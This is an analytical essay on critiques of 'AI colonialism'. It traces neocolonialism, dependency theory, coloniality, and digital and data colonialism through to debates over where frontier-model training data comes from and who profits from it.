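# AI colonialism and dependency: critiques of concentrating frontier AI in a few countries

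## What the critique says and the older theories behind it

Critics use the term "AI colonialism" for an arrangement in which a few countries build artificial intelligence and profit from it while the rest of the world supplies materials and buys the results. They focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, nearly all of which are built in the United States and China. They say data, labour and minerals flow to these two countries from the Global South, a political label for the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. They also say that finished models flow back, and that the recipients come to rely on products they had no part in shaping.

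*Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) finds this worry particularly in Africa and Latin America, and mentions South African policies that oblige foreign AI companies to take local partners. In its popular form the critique can be very compressed. An opinion piece on an American progressive news site, Common Dreams' *Oligarchical AI Neocolonialism* (2026), warns that countries whose servers and algorithms belong to foreigners will raise generations of "permanent digital tenants", who pay rent on resources and data that were theirs to begin with. That warning packs in several separate claims. Spelled out, the argument has five:

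1. A few states and firms control frontier AI.
2. They draw its inputs from other countries on unequal terms.
3. Those countries come to depend on the products, and on the values built into them.
4. This pattern is colonial, or dependent, in a morally relevant sense.
5. So decisions that the few take about AI, including decisions about catastrophic risk, lack legitimacy.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of global harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions for other people, as distinct from the power to do so.

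Each premise can be true while the next is false. A handful of firms could control frontier AI and still pay every miner and data worker well. A country could sell its minerals on bad terms and still not depend on foreign models, because few of its people use them or because it can switch suppliers. Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that developers in Africa pick their models on practical grounds, such as what they can afford, what they can get and how much control it leaves them. That does not sound like dependence, though developers can choose freely and still have only foreign models to choose from.

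Dependence need not be wrong, either. Germany depends on Taiwan for advanced chips without being its colony. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI models that the user does not own, accepts only the third premise. It borrows the idea that unequal access to AI will last from writers on data colonialism, but declines to judge their moral claims. Even a colonial pattern of trade would not settle who may decide about catastrophic risk. A government that buys cobalt on shameful terms might still have the right to stop a company on its soil from releasing a dangerous model.

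The fifth premise can also be argued without the middle three. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, the Cornell computer scientist Vashistha (2026) objects that the rest of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed. This objection relies only on the first premise and the principle that people who bear a risk should have some say in it, so fair prices for minerals would not answer it.

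### The supply chain from mine to model

The second and third premises are about a supply chain that starts with minerals, such as copper for wiring and tantalum for capacitors. Mines in central Africa and South America produce a good part of these metals, and Chinese plants refine a large share. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the specialised chips that train large models, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML. AI companies and their cloud suppliers then install the chips by the thousand in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling. The resulting processing power is called compute, and most of it is in the United States and China.

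Developers also need training data, so they gather text, images and computer code from the web, from books and from the people who use their products. Contractors, many of them in low-wage countries, hire people for data work, which includes labelling pictures, writing sample answers, rating a model's replies and filtering out violent material. Training runs all this data through the chips and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts and responds well. The finished model is a very large file.

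The company usually keeps the model file and sells access. A customer in Nairobi sends a question to a data centre, perhaps on another continent, and pays by the month or by the amount of text. The company can change the price or the model, or close the account. Some developers, notably Chinese ones, instead publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone with enough compute can download and run.

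Taiwan and the Netherlands hold links in the AI supply chain that neither great power can easily replace, so countries do not divide cleanly into colonisers and colonised. Poorer countries sit mostly at the two ends of the chain, as suppliers of minerals and data work and then as customers. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025), which examines data work in Argentina and Madagascar, describes how supplier firms on the lower tiers can often remain too subordinate to claim a share of the value they help to create. The benefits then do not spread locally, and the work can even pull resources away from other sectors. The paper also argues that "extraction", the critics' favourite word, is a generic metaphor and hard to turn into something measurable.

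### Colonialism and neocolonialism

"Colonial", in the fourth premise, can mean several things, and the meaning determines what a critic has to prove. In the narrow sense, colonialism is rule over a territory and its people by an outside power that subordinates them to its own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* notes that some scholars keep the word for settlement or direct government and call indirect control imperialism, while others treat the two words as synonyms. The political philosopher Butt (2013), in *Colonialism and Postcolonialism*, identifies three features that recur in descriptions of colonialism: domination, cultural imposition and exploitation. He also warns that a narrow definition excludes peoples who suffered something they call colonial, while a broad one turns almost any unequal relation between countries into colonialism.

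Taken as direct rule, the fourth premise is false. No AI company governs Kenya or Bolivia, and both countries have legislatures that can regulate AI. Critics who know this rest their case on Butt's other two features, or on a looser kind of domination. (What exactly made historical colonialism wrong is a further question, on which philosophers disagree.)

Kwame Nkrumah, the first president of independent Ghana, supplied a looser concept, neocolonialism. In *Neo-Colonialism, the Last Stage of Imperialism*, Nkrumah (1965) wrote that a state under neocolonialism has the outward trappings of sovereignty, but "its economic system and thus its political policy is directed from outside". The outside power can use troops, but more often it uses economic means. It obliges the state to take its manufactured goods and no one else's, pays part of the cost of government, places civil servants where they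 can dictate policy, or controls foreign exchange through the banks. Nkrumah also included ideological and cultural methods. The controlling power need not be the former ruler. In South Vietnam, control had passed from France to the United States, and in the Congo he saw control by a set of international financial interests that belonged to no particular state. Because the controlling power need not be a state, his concept fits technology companies much better than colonialism proper does.

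Nkrumah wanted foreign capital to come in under a plan that the receiving government had drawn up for its own purposes, and he thought the investor might even earn more that way. He cared about who decides. Applying his test to AI would mean asking whether a government could refuse foreign models and what would happen if it did, rather than whether the country buys them or how much it pays. The answer can be hard to see when a foreign product carries a national label. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) relays a warning that "sovereign AI" offerings, sold as a way for countries to control their own AI, can conceal a worldwide dependency on the United States, which is close to what Nkrumah meant by trappings.

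Nkrumah wrote that neocolonialism gives its practitioners "power without responsibility", because an old-fashioned empire at least had to justify its actions to its own public. Of the four older ideas, this comes nearest to the fifth premise. He also granted that a client state keeps some room for manoeuvre and may be able "to change masters", which in 1965 meant turning to the socialist countries. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, reports that countries of the Global South are gaining new choices as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer. A defender of the present order can cite these choices as evidence of competition. Nkrumah would have asked whether the buyer gains more control or only changes supplier.

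### Dependency theory

Neocolonialism requires someone to direct a country, but dependency theorists, most of them Latin American, tried to show that a country can be stuck even if nobody gives it orders. The historian Love traces their tradition directly to Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist who worked for the United Nations. Prebisch (1950), in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, divided the world economy into an industrial centre and a periphery that produces food and raw materials. Standard trade theory held that the periphery had no need to industrialise because, as factories at the centre improved, their goods would get cheaper and everyone who bought them would share in the progress.

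If a region in West Africa sells cotton to Manchester and buys cloth back, the standard theory is that better looms make the cloth cheaper and so benefit the growers. Prebisch used British trade figures to compare how much a fixed quantity of primary exports could buy in manufactured goods in different periods. With 1876–80 set at 100, the figure for 1936–38 was 64.1. If cotton and cloth followed the average, a bale that once bought 100 yards of cloth bought only 64 by 1936–38, and a grower who still wanted 100 yards had to sell 56 per cent more cotton.

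His explanation is that mill workers can resist pay cuts better than farm labourers can. In a boom, profits rise in Manchester, and competition for workers and pressure from trade unions turn part of them into higher wages. In the slump that follows, the mill workers keep those wages. The price of cotton falls instead, because farm labourers without unions cannot defend their incomes. Raw-material prices rise faster than cloth prices in the boom but fall further in the slump, so each cycle leaves the growers a little worse off. The centre ends up keeping the whole gain from its own looms and getting part of the gain from better farming.

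Prebisch regretted that his indexes did not account for changes in the quality of manufactured goods, so part of the decline may reflect better products. The decline was also uneven, though he described it as steady. The index still stood at 85.8 in 1906–10 and had dropped to 67.3 by 1921–25, with a world war in between. He drew the moderate conclusion that Latin America should build industry while continuing to trade and to accept foreign investment. He expressly passed no moral judgement, and wrote that one could argue that countries which had worked to become efficient owed nobody a share of the gains. The founder of the tradition thus offered something like the second and third premises but did not argue for the fourth.

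Andre Gunder Frank (1966), in *The Development of Underdevelopment*, argued that the capitalist expansion that enriched the "metropolis" also made its "satellites" poor, so poor countries are not at an earlier stage of the path rich countries took. His strongest example was Brazil, where the Northeast and later the interior of Minas Gerais each prospered as an export region, then declined when outside buyers lost interest. By this argument, a cotton-exporting region is poor because of the cotton trade and can develop only by cutting most of its ties with the metropolis. Antunes de Oliveira, in *A Radical Invitation for Latin America*, counts the essay among the founding texts of dependency theory and notes that readers have both followed and denounced it.

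One of the critics was Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist who later became president of Brazil and who wrote the other classic of the school with Enzo Faletto. Cardoso's *Dependency and Development in Latin America* reproduces figures showing that manufacturing made up 34 per cent of United States direct investment in Latin America by 1968, up from 7 per cent in 1929. In Brazil it was 69 per cent. Volkswagen and General Motors were building cars there to sell to Brazilians, and a company that sells to Brazilians needs some of them to prosper. Cardoso therefore argued that dependency and development "are not contradictory terms". The countries were still dependent because the machines and technology came from abroad and profits left as payments for licences and patents. In the cotton example, the region now has its own mill and a growing economy, but it must import every loom. Cardoso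 added that such development happens only where corporations include a country in their plans, and that most of the Third World was not in that position.

The disagreement between Frank and Cardoso applies to AI almost unchanged. Critics who hold that AI will make poor countries poorer are taking Frank's side, and a thriving software industry in Lagos would be evidence against their view. Critics on Cardoso's side could see the same industry thrive for years on rented American models and still consider it an example of dependency.

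The usual definition of dependence is broad enough for both. Dos Santos (1970), in *The Structure of Dependence*, called an economy dependent when it is subject to another economy whose development and expansion condition its own. He allowed that the immediate effect could be good or bad. He also described a technological form of dependence that took hold after the Second World War, in which big companies charge royalties for the use of their patented machines or bring them in as their own investment, instead of simply selling them. Selling access to a model while keeping the weights closely resembles this. Open-weight models differ because users keep a copy of the weights, though they still need someone's chips to run them.

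The Brazilian economist Ruy Mauro Marini thought that Frank had blurred colonialism and dependency. In *Dialectics of Dependency*, which the magazine Cosmonaut published in English in 2021, he insisted that the two are different despite the continuity between them. He reserved "dependency" for subordination between formally independent nations. The "or" in the fourth premise therefore separates two distinct claims, and evidence of dependency is not by itself evidence of colonialism.

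The cotton story has become a common analogy in writing about AI. In *The New Extraction*, the blogger Diallo (2026) tells it with West African cotton and Manchester mills, then compares data to the cotton and AI to the cloth. The analogy lacks an equivalent of Prebisch's table, a record of how much AI a given amount of data or data work buys from year to year.

### The coloniality of power

The fourth idea, the "coloniality of power", is less about trade. From the early 1990s the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used the term for the hierarchies that colonial rule created and that outlived it. Most of Latin America became independent in the early nineteenth century, but in his account its societies went on sorting people by race, a classification that took shape with the conquest of the Americas. Race had determined who did forced labour and who earned wages. Knowledge was ranked too,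 with European ways of knowing treated as universal and all others as local or backward. Prebisch had made a similar complaint about economic theory, which he said had a "false sense of universality" when seen from the periphery.

*Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to the teaching of computer science. It argues that Bangladeshi education treats local expertise as derivative, that students learn to serve global labour markets more than to work on problems at home, and that graduates may end up annotating data for foreign systems instead of inventing their own. Coloniality is hard to tell apart from plain shortage, though. The paper also reports scarce processors and too little training for teachers, and a poor country with no colonial past might well have the same problems. But the charge does not depend on poverty. It would also apply to a country that earned good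 money from data work and bought its AI cheaply from competing suppliers, if the models handled its language and learning as a minor variant of someone else's.

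## How the ideas of digital, data and AI colonialism developed and differ

Nkrumah, Prebisch and Quijano wrote about mines, factories and schools. The American media scholar Herbert Schiller made a related argument about communications in *Mass Communication and American Empire* (1969). He argued that satellites and broadcasting were drawing the world's media into a system that served the American military and American business, and that poorer countries that imported the equipment and programmes would also take in commercial values. Importing television goes further than importing looms, which a country can use to weave its own patterns, because the content is imported too.

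In the 1970s the governments of poorer countries took up the complaint and campaigned in UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, for a "New World Information and Communication Order". According to *Digital Bandung*, an essay in The Ideas Letter on the language of empire in writing about technology, they wanted to loosen the industrial North's hold on telephone wires, submarine cables, news services and televised entertainment. A UNESCO commission under the Irish politician Seán MacBride supported their case in a 1980 report. The United States and Britain condemned the report as an attack on press freedom, and both had left UNESCO by the end of 1985. They had some reason to worry, since a government that controls the news entering its country can also censor it.

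Those campaigners were states asking for sovereignty. Today's critics of technology companies seldom ask for it. One reason, according to The Ideas Letter, is that authoritarian governments have made the most effective attempts to fence off the web.

The vocabulary took longer to settle. Thomas McPhail's book *Electronic Colonialism* appeared in 1981. *Colonialismo digital*, a 2026 literature review by García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, traces "digital colonialism" to Leslie Regan, who wrote in 2000 about transnational companies with power over a global market, and to Melinda Robins's 2002 study of women online in Senegal. Other scholars credit the Italian philosopher Roberto Casati, who used the phrase in 2013 for the belief that any activity that can move onto a screen should do so. His criticism was largely about reading habits and did not concern poor countries.

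### Free Basics and the activists

The phrase reached a wider public through Free Basics, a Facebook programme that gave phone users in poor countries free access to a small part of the internet. *Access granted* (Nothias, 2020) tells its history. The programme relied on zero-rating, in which a mobile operator does not charge for the data that certain services use. When the app launched in Zambia in July 2014, it offered 13 free services, including Facebook, Google, Wikipedia, a job portal and a maternal health site, but users still had to pay for everything else. Mark Zuckerberg had told operators that people who tried part of the internet for free would later pay for the rest, and his interviewer on stage called the service a "gateway drug".

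India was Facebook's main target, with about a billion people not yet online. The activist group Save the Internet objected that Facebook was choosing what first-time users could see and favouring Western services over Indian start-ups. Facebook opened the platform to any service that met its technical requirements and renamed it from Internet.org to Free Basics. It also bought advertisements across the country and prompted its Indian users to send the telecoms regulator a pre-written email of support. In February 2016 the regulator banned zero-rated services anyway. Marc Andreessen, a member of Facebook's board, then tweeted that "Anti-Colonialism has been economically catastrophic for India for decades". Nothias recounts that, after the outrage this caused, critics routinely cited Free Basics as the perfect example of digital colonialism.

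In Africa the programme spread with little protest. Facebook published no reliable list of countries, so Nothias tested the Free Basics site from nearly every African country using a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. He found it live in 28 countries in July 2019, and counts 32 that had offered it at some point. African digital rights groups had more urgent opponents, including governments. The Ugandan entrepreneur Sherifah Tumusiime was due to write a post on the dangers of Free Basics, but on election day in 2016 her government blocked social media and mobile money, so she wrote about the government instead. The think tank Research ICT Africa generally defended zero-rating as a way for people with little money to get online. Egypt banned Free Basics, but reportedly because Facebook would not let the government spy on its users.

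Technical faults also led to charges for some users of Facebook's free version, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2022 and Nothias cites in an interview for NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*. Together, these users paid about $7.8 million a month in the year from July 2020.

The case is mixed evidence of colonialism. India passes Nkrumah's test, since it refused and the only retaliation Nothias describes is a tweet. But India had a billion future customers to bargain with and a well-organised technology industry that wanted the ban. Malawi had neither, and no African country had a net neutrality law (requiring operators to treat all internet traffic equally) that would have allowed a regulator to act.

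Free Basics also bears on who invented the critique. Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, argues that digital rights activists from the Global South had been developing and popularising these ideas for a decade. He thinks that this, together with the older precedents, explains why scholars in law, computer science, anthropology and sociology arrived at similar theories at about the same time. In the NYU interview he says more strongly that the activists "inspired the current wave of critical scholarship". The dates mostly fit this account, since the activist network Global Voices was using "digital colonialism" in 2017, before most of the academic work appeared. But scholars had also been developing their own critiques, and computer scientists proposed "postcolonial computing" in 2010, before Free Basics existed. The Indian activists, mostly urban professionals,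 also borrowed hashtags and tactics from the American campaign for net neutrality, so the critique was international from the start.

### Metaphor, ownership or land grab

The geographer Jim Thatcher and colleagues introduced the term "data colonialism" in 2016. They built on David Harvey's idea of "accumulation by dispossession", in which companies grow rich by taking over what people already had, as landlords did when they fenced off common land. In data colonialism, companies take the record of people's daily lives. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, point out that Thatcher and colleagues offered the term only as a metaphor. They used capitalism to explain the taking of data and colonialism only as a comparison. Such a metaphor is easy to defend because nobody has to show that one country dominates another.

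Michael Kwet made a stronger claim in 2019. He defined digital colonialism as a structural form of domination, exercised through centralised ownership and control of software, hardware and network connectivity. In the case of the user in Lusaka, for example, foreign companies wrote her app and can change it, own the servers that store her messages, and decide which sites she can reach without charge on Free Basics. In *Digital colonialism*, a later essay for the Transnational Institute, Kwet argues that the old colonial powers depended on owning territory and infrastructure, and that a handful of mostly American corporations now own the technology on which the Global South runs.

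Kwet's claim can be checked because it is about ownership. The colonialism he describes also has a clear direction, from the United States to the Global South. Couldry and Mejias complain that he says little about Chinese companies in Africa. Kwet has replied, in effect, that American companies have far more global power. That defence is weaker for frontier AI, where China is one of the two leading powers.

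The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias are the best-known writers on the subject. By The Ideas Letter's count, their 2018 article on data colonialism has over 2,000 academic citations, about twice as many as Kwet's. They insist that they mean the term literally. *Making data colonialism liveable* (Couldry and Mejias, 2019) argues that colonialism mattered in the long run because of its function, which was to take resources and make the taking seem normal. It argues that companies now do the same to human life by turning it into data from which they can profit, though the methods, scale and violence have changed. In the paper's account, the only earlier event to open up so large a new resource was the European seizure of land and labour that began in the late fifteenth century. That seizure helped to pay for industrial capitalism, and the paper suggests that the taking of data may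 likewise prepare a new stage of capitalism whose shape nobody yet knows.

Couldry and Mejias use the term "data relations" for the arrangements that make it possible for companies to collect people's data. A delivery driver who must run a tracking app to get work is in one, and so is a parent who accepts a school platform's terms. Couldry and Mejias expect such relations to become as ordinary as working for a wage. The companies they list include Amazon, Apple and Google, but also Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as well as data brokers and firms that track goods and staff for other businesses.

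So the claim is literal only if one accepts their definition. Someone who thinks that colonialism needs an outside ruler will see a metaphor after all. Couldry and Mejias do try to cover more than exploitation. Of Butt's other two features, domination becomes subjection to constant data collection, and cultural imposition becomes the belief that Big Data knows best. (Whether anyone can "extract" data, which the user still has afterwards, is a separate dispute.)

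The bigger difficulty for a critic of AI colonialism is that Couldry and Mejias's theory of data colonialism makes nearly everyone a colonial subject. A commuter in London gives up the same kinds of data as a user in Lusaka. *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (Couldry and Mejias, 2025) applies the idea to developments in the American government. If Americans are among the colonised, the theory cannot by itself show that poorer countries suffer a special wrong. Couldry and Mejias partly answer this by distinguishing the new seizure of data from a more familiar process, in which the legacy of the old empires still shapes what companies do. Their example of the second process is Free Basics. That process does run from North to South, but it is much closer to Kwet's theory than to their own.

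### From data to AI

In 2020 two papers moved the argument from data collection to the systems that developers build with the data. In one of them, *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that Western technology monopolies seek the kind of power over African societies that colonial rulers had, but through selling products as solutions to social problems. She warned that imported systems crowd out local ones and bring in assumptions from elsewhere. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo cite her on phrases such as "data-rich continent", which treat a population as a resource to be mined. Her criticism includes the finished product, as Schiller's had included television programmes.

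Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, started from Quijano. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so this was partly criticism from inside the industry. They kept "colonialism" for the historical thing, and "algorithmic coloniality" is their name for what survives of it in the way that algorithms allocate resources, shape behaviour and reinforce existing discrimination. They divide it into three forms:

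- Oppression, as when predictive policing falls hardest on groups that the police already treated unfairly.
- Exploitation, which covers badly paid data work and the testing of unfinished systems on people whom the law protects poorly.
- Dispossession, in which rules and standards concentrate power and assets in few hands.

They cite Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, as an example of exploitation. In their account, it tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weaker there, and planned to use them later in the United States and Britain. The Kenyan example does not fit well, because the American presidential election and the Brexit referendum were over by August 2017. Two of their other cases come from rich countries. New Zealand's government first aimed a child-welfare algorithm at Māori families, and the company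 Palantir tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval.

Dispossession, as Mohamed and colleagues describe it, is the part most relevant to legitimacy. They cite a survey of AI ethics guidelines in which Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were under-represented. They also note that India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit because they did not think it reflected their interests. This complaint, like Vashistha's, is about who writes the rules. The paper proposes reforms, such as designing systems together with the people who will live with them. Couldry and Mejias want to challenge data collection itself, and they regard the paper's project as narrower than their own.

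Two books brought the argument to general readers in 2025. *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao, follows the company's supply chain to data workers in Kenya and people who live near planned data centres in South America. Hao had written a series on AI colonialism for *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. She uses empire as a metaphor, meaning that AI companies take resources that are not theirs, exploit labour, dominate research and justify it all by the need to beat a worse rival. Her main contribution is reporting, and she covers the whole supply chain, while earlier writers had mostly focused on data. In *The New Empire of AI*, Rachel Adams, who runs a research centre on AI governance in South Africa, focuses more on inequality between countries and argues that AI is widening a gap that colonial rule opened.

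Not every work with "empire" in its title makes a claim about colonialism. According to The Ideas Letter, for instance, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023) is about American, European and Chinese ways of combining government with corporate power.

In 2025, Nothias tried to combine these strands in a typology of six core features. He defines digital colonialism as a social system in which a few key actors use digital technologies to operate worldwide, with very unequal power. They extract profit, data, labour and natural resources, and make others dependent on their products. They also reproduce, speed up or create forms of violence, and impose their own cultural norms in the name of progress and benevolent help. The typology is a fair summary of the literature, but it is hard to use as a test because it does not specify how to classify a company that meets half of the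 conditions.

| Author | Who colonises | What they take | Who is colonised | Is the claim literal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thatcher and colleagues | Companies that collect data | Records of daily life | People who use digital services | No, a metaphor |
| Kwet | American technology companies | Profit, data and control of infrastructure | Countries of the Global South | Yes, it continues economic imperialism |
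| Couldry and Mejias | American and Chinese companies | Human life in the form of data | Nearly everyone | Yes, if function defines colonialism |
| Birhane | Western technology monopolies | Data, markets and influence | African societies | Partly: similar aims, new methods |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Powerful governments and companies | Labour, test subjects and a say in the rules | Marginalised people in poor and rich countries | They claim coloniality, not colonialism |
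| Hao | AI companies, above all OpenAI | Data, creative work, labour, land and water | Data workers, artists and communities near data centres | No, a metaphor |
| Adams | The companies and countries that lead in AI | Labour, resources and a share of the gains | Poorer countries, especially in Africa | Yes, it continues colonial history |
| Nothias | A handful of global actors | Profit, data, labour and natural resources | Mainly the Global South | Yes, as a present-day social system |

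These theorists can disagree about a single case. Suppose a Kenyan company built an app, ran it on its own servers in Nairobi and collected data on everything its Kenyan users did. Couldry and Mejias would have to call that data colonialism, while Kwet would see a country escaping colonialism. Evidence for one theory can therefore count against another, so citing them all together doesn't make clear which claim a critic is making.

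### Three uses of one term

García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo tried to measure this confusion. In the spring of 2025 they searched ten academic databases for "digital colonialism" and its Spanish equivalent, which returned 1,175 records, or 631 without duplicates. They read 132 texts in full and kept 51, all published since 2015. Of these, 36 (about 71 per cent) had a lead author at an institution in a richer country, most often the United States (13) or Britain (10). South Africa came third with four. Forty-five of the 51 texts were in English.

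That share is awkward for a literature about the dominance of rich countries, although the reviewers note that research in general is even more lopsided. It is also weak evidence for or against Nothias's claim that activists came first, because the reviewers left out reports, manuals and other writing that was not peer reviewed, which is where activists mostly publish. They also did not search the specialised African and Chinese databases or use "data colonialism" as a search term, and the 51 include neither Thatcher's article nor the one by Mohamed and colleagues.

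They sort the texts into three uses of the term, which place Spain differently. In the metaphorical use, companies treat their users as colonisers treated the colonised, so a Spaniard on Facebook is in much the same position as a Zambian. In the sequential use, technology companies have begun a new stage of colonialism with a different geography, and they can dominate whole states. One article of this kind describes Spain, once the centre of an empire, as becoming a "digital colony". In the continuist use, digital technology prolongs the domination of the countries that Europe once ruled, and Spain cannot be a colony because it is still among the dominant countries.

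The continuist writers look for specific links with the past. Some are institutional, such as trade rules that let data flow freely to the old colonial centres. Others are weaker evidence of continuity. For example, Google named an undersea cable after Olaudah Equiano, the eighteenth-century abolitionist, and two of these writers object that it follows the route he travelled as a slave. The name may be tactless, but ships and cables both follow the African coast because of geography.

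The reviewers' sorting is rough in places. They class a 2019 article by Couldry and Mejias as metaphorical, although the pair wrote in the same year that they use the word "not as a metaphor", and set their argument in five centuries of history. The reviewers class a later article by the pair as continuist. The purely metaphorical use may also be rare, since the reviewers report that up to 92 per cent of the 51 articles include some history or a North–South framework, which leaves about four.

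García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo recommend that only continuist authors keep the term "digital colonialism". Metaphorical authors should write "data extractivism" and sequential ones "digital coloniality". The first change would help, because "data extractivism" describes the act without invoking colonial history. The second seems backwards, because the review, like Quijano, treats coloniality as a legacy of colonial rule, which is what continuist authors say they have found. Sequential authors say that the old division between colonizers and colonies no longer matters. If Spain is now a colony of American software companies, as their view allows, its dependence is not a legacy of Spanish colonial rule.

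## How data is taken and who profits from it

Most of these theories count data among the things technology companies take. Companies obtain this data in several quite different ways. Some people whose data ends up in a frontier model signed a contract, while others don't know their data was used.

### How developers get data

Most of the text comes from scraping, in which programs called crawlers download web pages in bulk. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, gives its crawls away and lists Google, Meta and an institute in Abu Dhabi among those who have built training sets from them. Site owners can post a file asking crawlers to stay away, but a crawler's operator can ignore it. Nobody asks the people who wrote the pages for permission or pays them. Any conditions they set also tend to get lost. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues,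 2024) audited nearly 4,000 public datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet over 80 per cent of the source material in the widely used ones came with a ban on commercial use.

The law on scraping varies. The European Union lets companies copy public text for analysis unless the owner has opted out. India's data protection act of 2023 does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves. In the United States, a federal judge held in June 2025 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, so a Kenyan novelist whose publisher had never registered a book would get nothing even if Anthropic had pirated it.

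Chatbot conversations are another source of data. By 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out, but excluded business customers' conversations by default. A bank in Lagos with a business account is therefore excluded automatically, while its customers with free accounts have to change a setting. The legal basis for the training is the terms of service and whatever privacy law the user's country enforces. Users aren't paid for their conversations, though most use the chatbot for free.

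Owners of large archives do get paid. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit, an American discussion site, about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. The users get none of it, because they licensed their posts to Reddit when they signed up. Contract and copyright law govern such deals, and consent comes from the rights holder, who is often not the author.

Developers have to ask people to produce text in languages that have little of it online. In *Amplify Initiative* (2025), a Google project, 155 experts in five African countries, including doctors and bankers, wrote 8,091 test questions in seven languages, and the paper credits them as "data authors". Mozilla's Common Voice collects recordings from volunteers, who give up their rights so that anyone, including OpenAI, can use the recordings for free. Consent is clearest in projects like these, but the contract determines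 whether contributors are paid and who owns the result.

Companies that want health records deal with hospitals or governments rather than with patients. In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London began giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for an app that warned doctors of kidney damage. Britain's privacy regulator ruled in 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law. In December 2025 Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing part of a health aid agreement with the United States after a consumer group objected. That agreement concerned disease control rather than AI, but an AI developer could seek a similar one, in which a government consents on behalf of millions of patients.

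### The "data rich" dispute

People who want poorer countries to join the AI economy often call them "data rich". Hao (2026) objects to the phrase in *Data Rich*, an interview that the AI Now Institute published for India's AI summit. She argues that governments without capital offer their people, minerals and data to get a say in AI. She sympathises, since colonial rule is part of the reason they have so little else to offer. But she thinks the bargain gives richer countries even more power to set the agenda. She quotes the heads of Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, who call data "the last frontier of colonization". They compare it to land that settlers took from their people and then tried to sell back to them.

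In *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, the legal scholar Arun (2025) explains how the law makes this possible. Where data protection is weak, companies can collect whatever data they like, and contract and trade-secret law then let them stop others from using it. The best reason to call this appropriation is that the same data is treated as free for anyone to take until a company collects it, and as that company's private property afterward.

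The comparison with land is flawed because data is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else. A farmer who loses a field can no longer plant it, but if OpenAI copies the archive of a Swahili newspaper, the newspaper still has its archive.

Data is non-rival, which means that copying it does not deprive people of the data itself. They can still lose income or privacy. A publisher whose articles are copied may lose readers if they start getting the same information from a chatbot, and a patient whose medical records leak loses privacy. A critic who claims such a loss has to show it case by case.

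Arun also warns that words like "extraction" wrongly suggest that data has a raw form, like oil in the ground. Someone first has to decide what to record and which categories to sort people into. She suggests that recording data is more like rebuilding a seafaring town without piers than stealing a community's land. If data exists only because someone collected and organised it, the collector created part of its value, which weakens the charge of theft. But the people it describes gain a new complaint, that they had no say in the categories, and a fair price would not resolve it.

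### Where the training data comes from

If frontier models depend on the Global South's data, a good part of their training text should come from there. Nobody outside the companies can check this directly. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that developers have stopped publishing what their models train on, and that the last commercial model with a disclosed composition was trained mainly on English. The public web is the best substitute for the undisclosed data.

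In Common Crawl's statistics for 2026, 29.7 per cent of pages have web addresses with European endings such as .de, 8.9 per cent have Asian endings, 3.0 per cent South American and 0.6 per cent African. The African share has doubled from 0.3 per cent in 2017, but nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa. These figures are rough because 45 per cent of pages end in .com or .net, which could be from anywhere. Language data show a similar imbalance, however. In August 2026, English was the language of 49.5 per cent of websites, followed by Spanish with 6 per cent, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*.

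Image and music datasets are also geographically skewed. Basu, Bahl and colleagues, in *Where Do Images Come From*, used place names in captions to trace the images in three large datasets and found that the United States, Britain and Canada dominate. *Missing Melodies* (2024) found that about 86 per cent of the hours in music datasets are music of the Global North. The organisations that assemble datasets are even more concentrated. Longpre and colleagues attribute 93 per cent of the text in their audit to organisations in North America and Europe, and under 0.2 per cent to those in Africa and South America.

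So for text, "data rich" is close to the opposite of the truth. Critics often say both that companies extract Africa's data and that Africa is missing from the data, and for any one kind of data these complaints pull against each other. If developers have taken hardly any Amharic text, Amharic speakers may have a grievance about neglect, but they don't have much of one about theft. The extraction complaint fits other material better, such as speech, health records and chatbot conversations. (India was already ChatGPT's second-largest market in 2025, so the logs may look quite different from the web.)

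Scarcity can also help the seller. A developer can scrape English text without asking anyone, but may have to negotiate with the speakers of a small language to get good recordings of it. A poor country can trade its data away for very little, as Hao rightly says, but it can also refuse to hand over data that nobody can scrape.

### What a royalty would be worth

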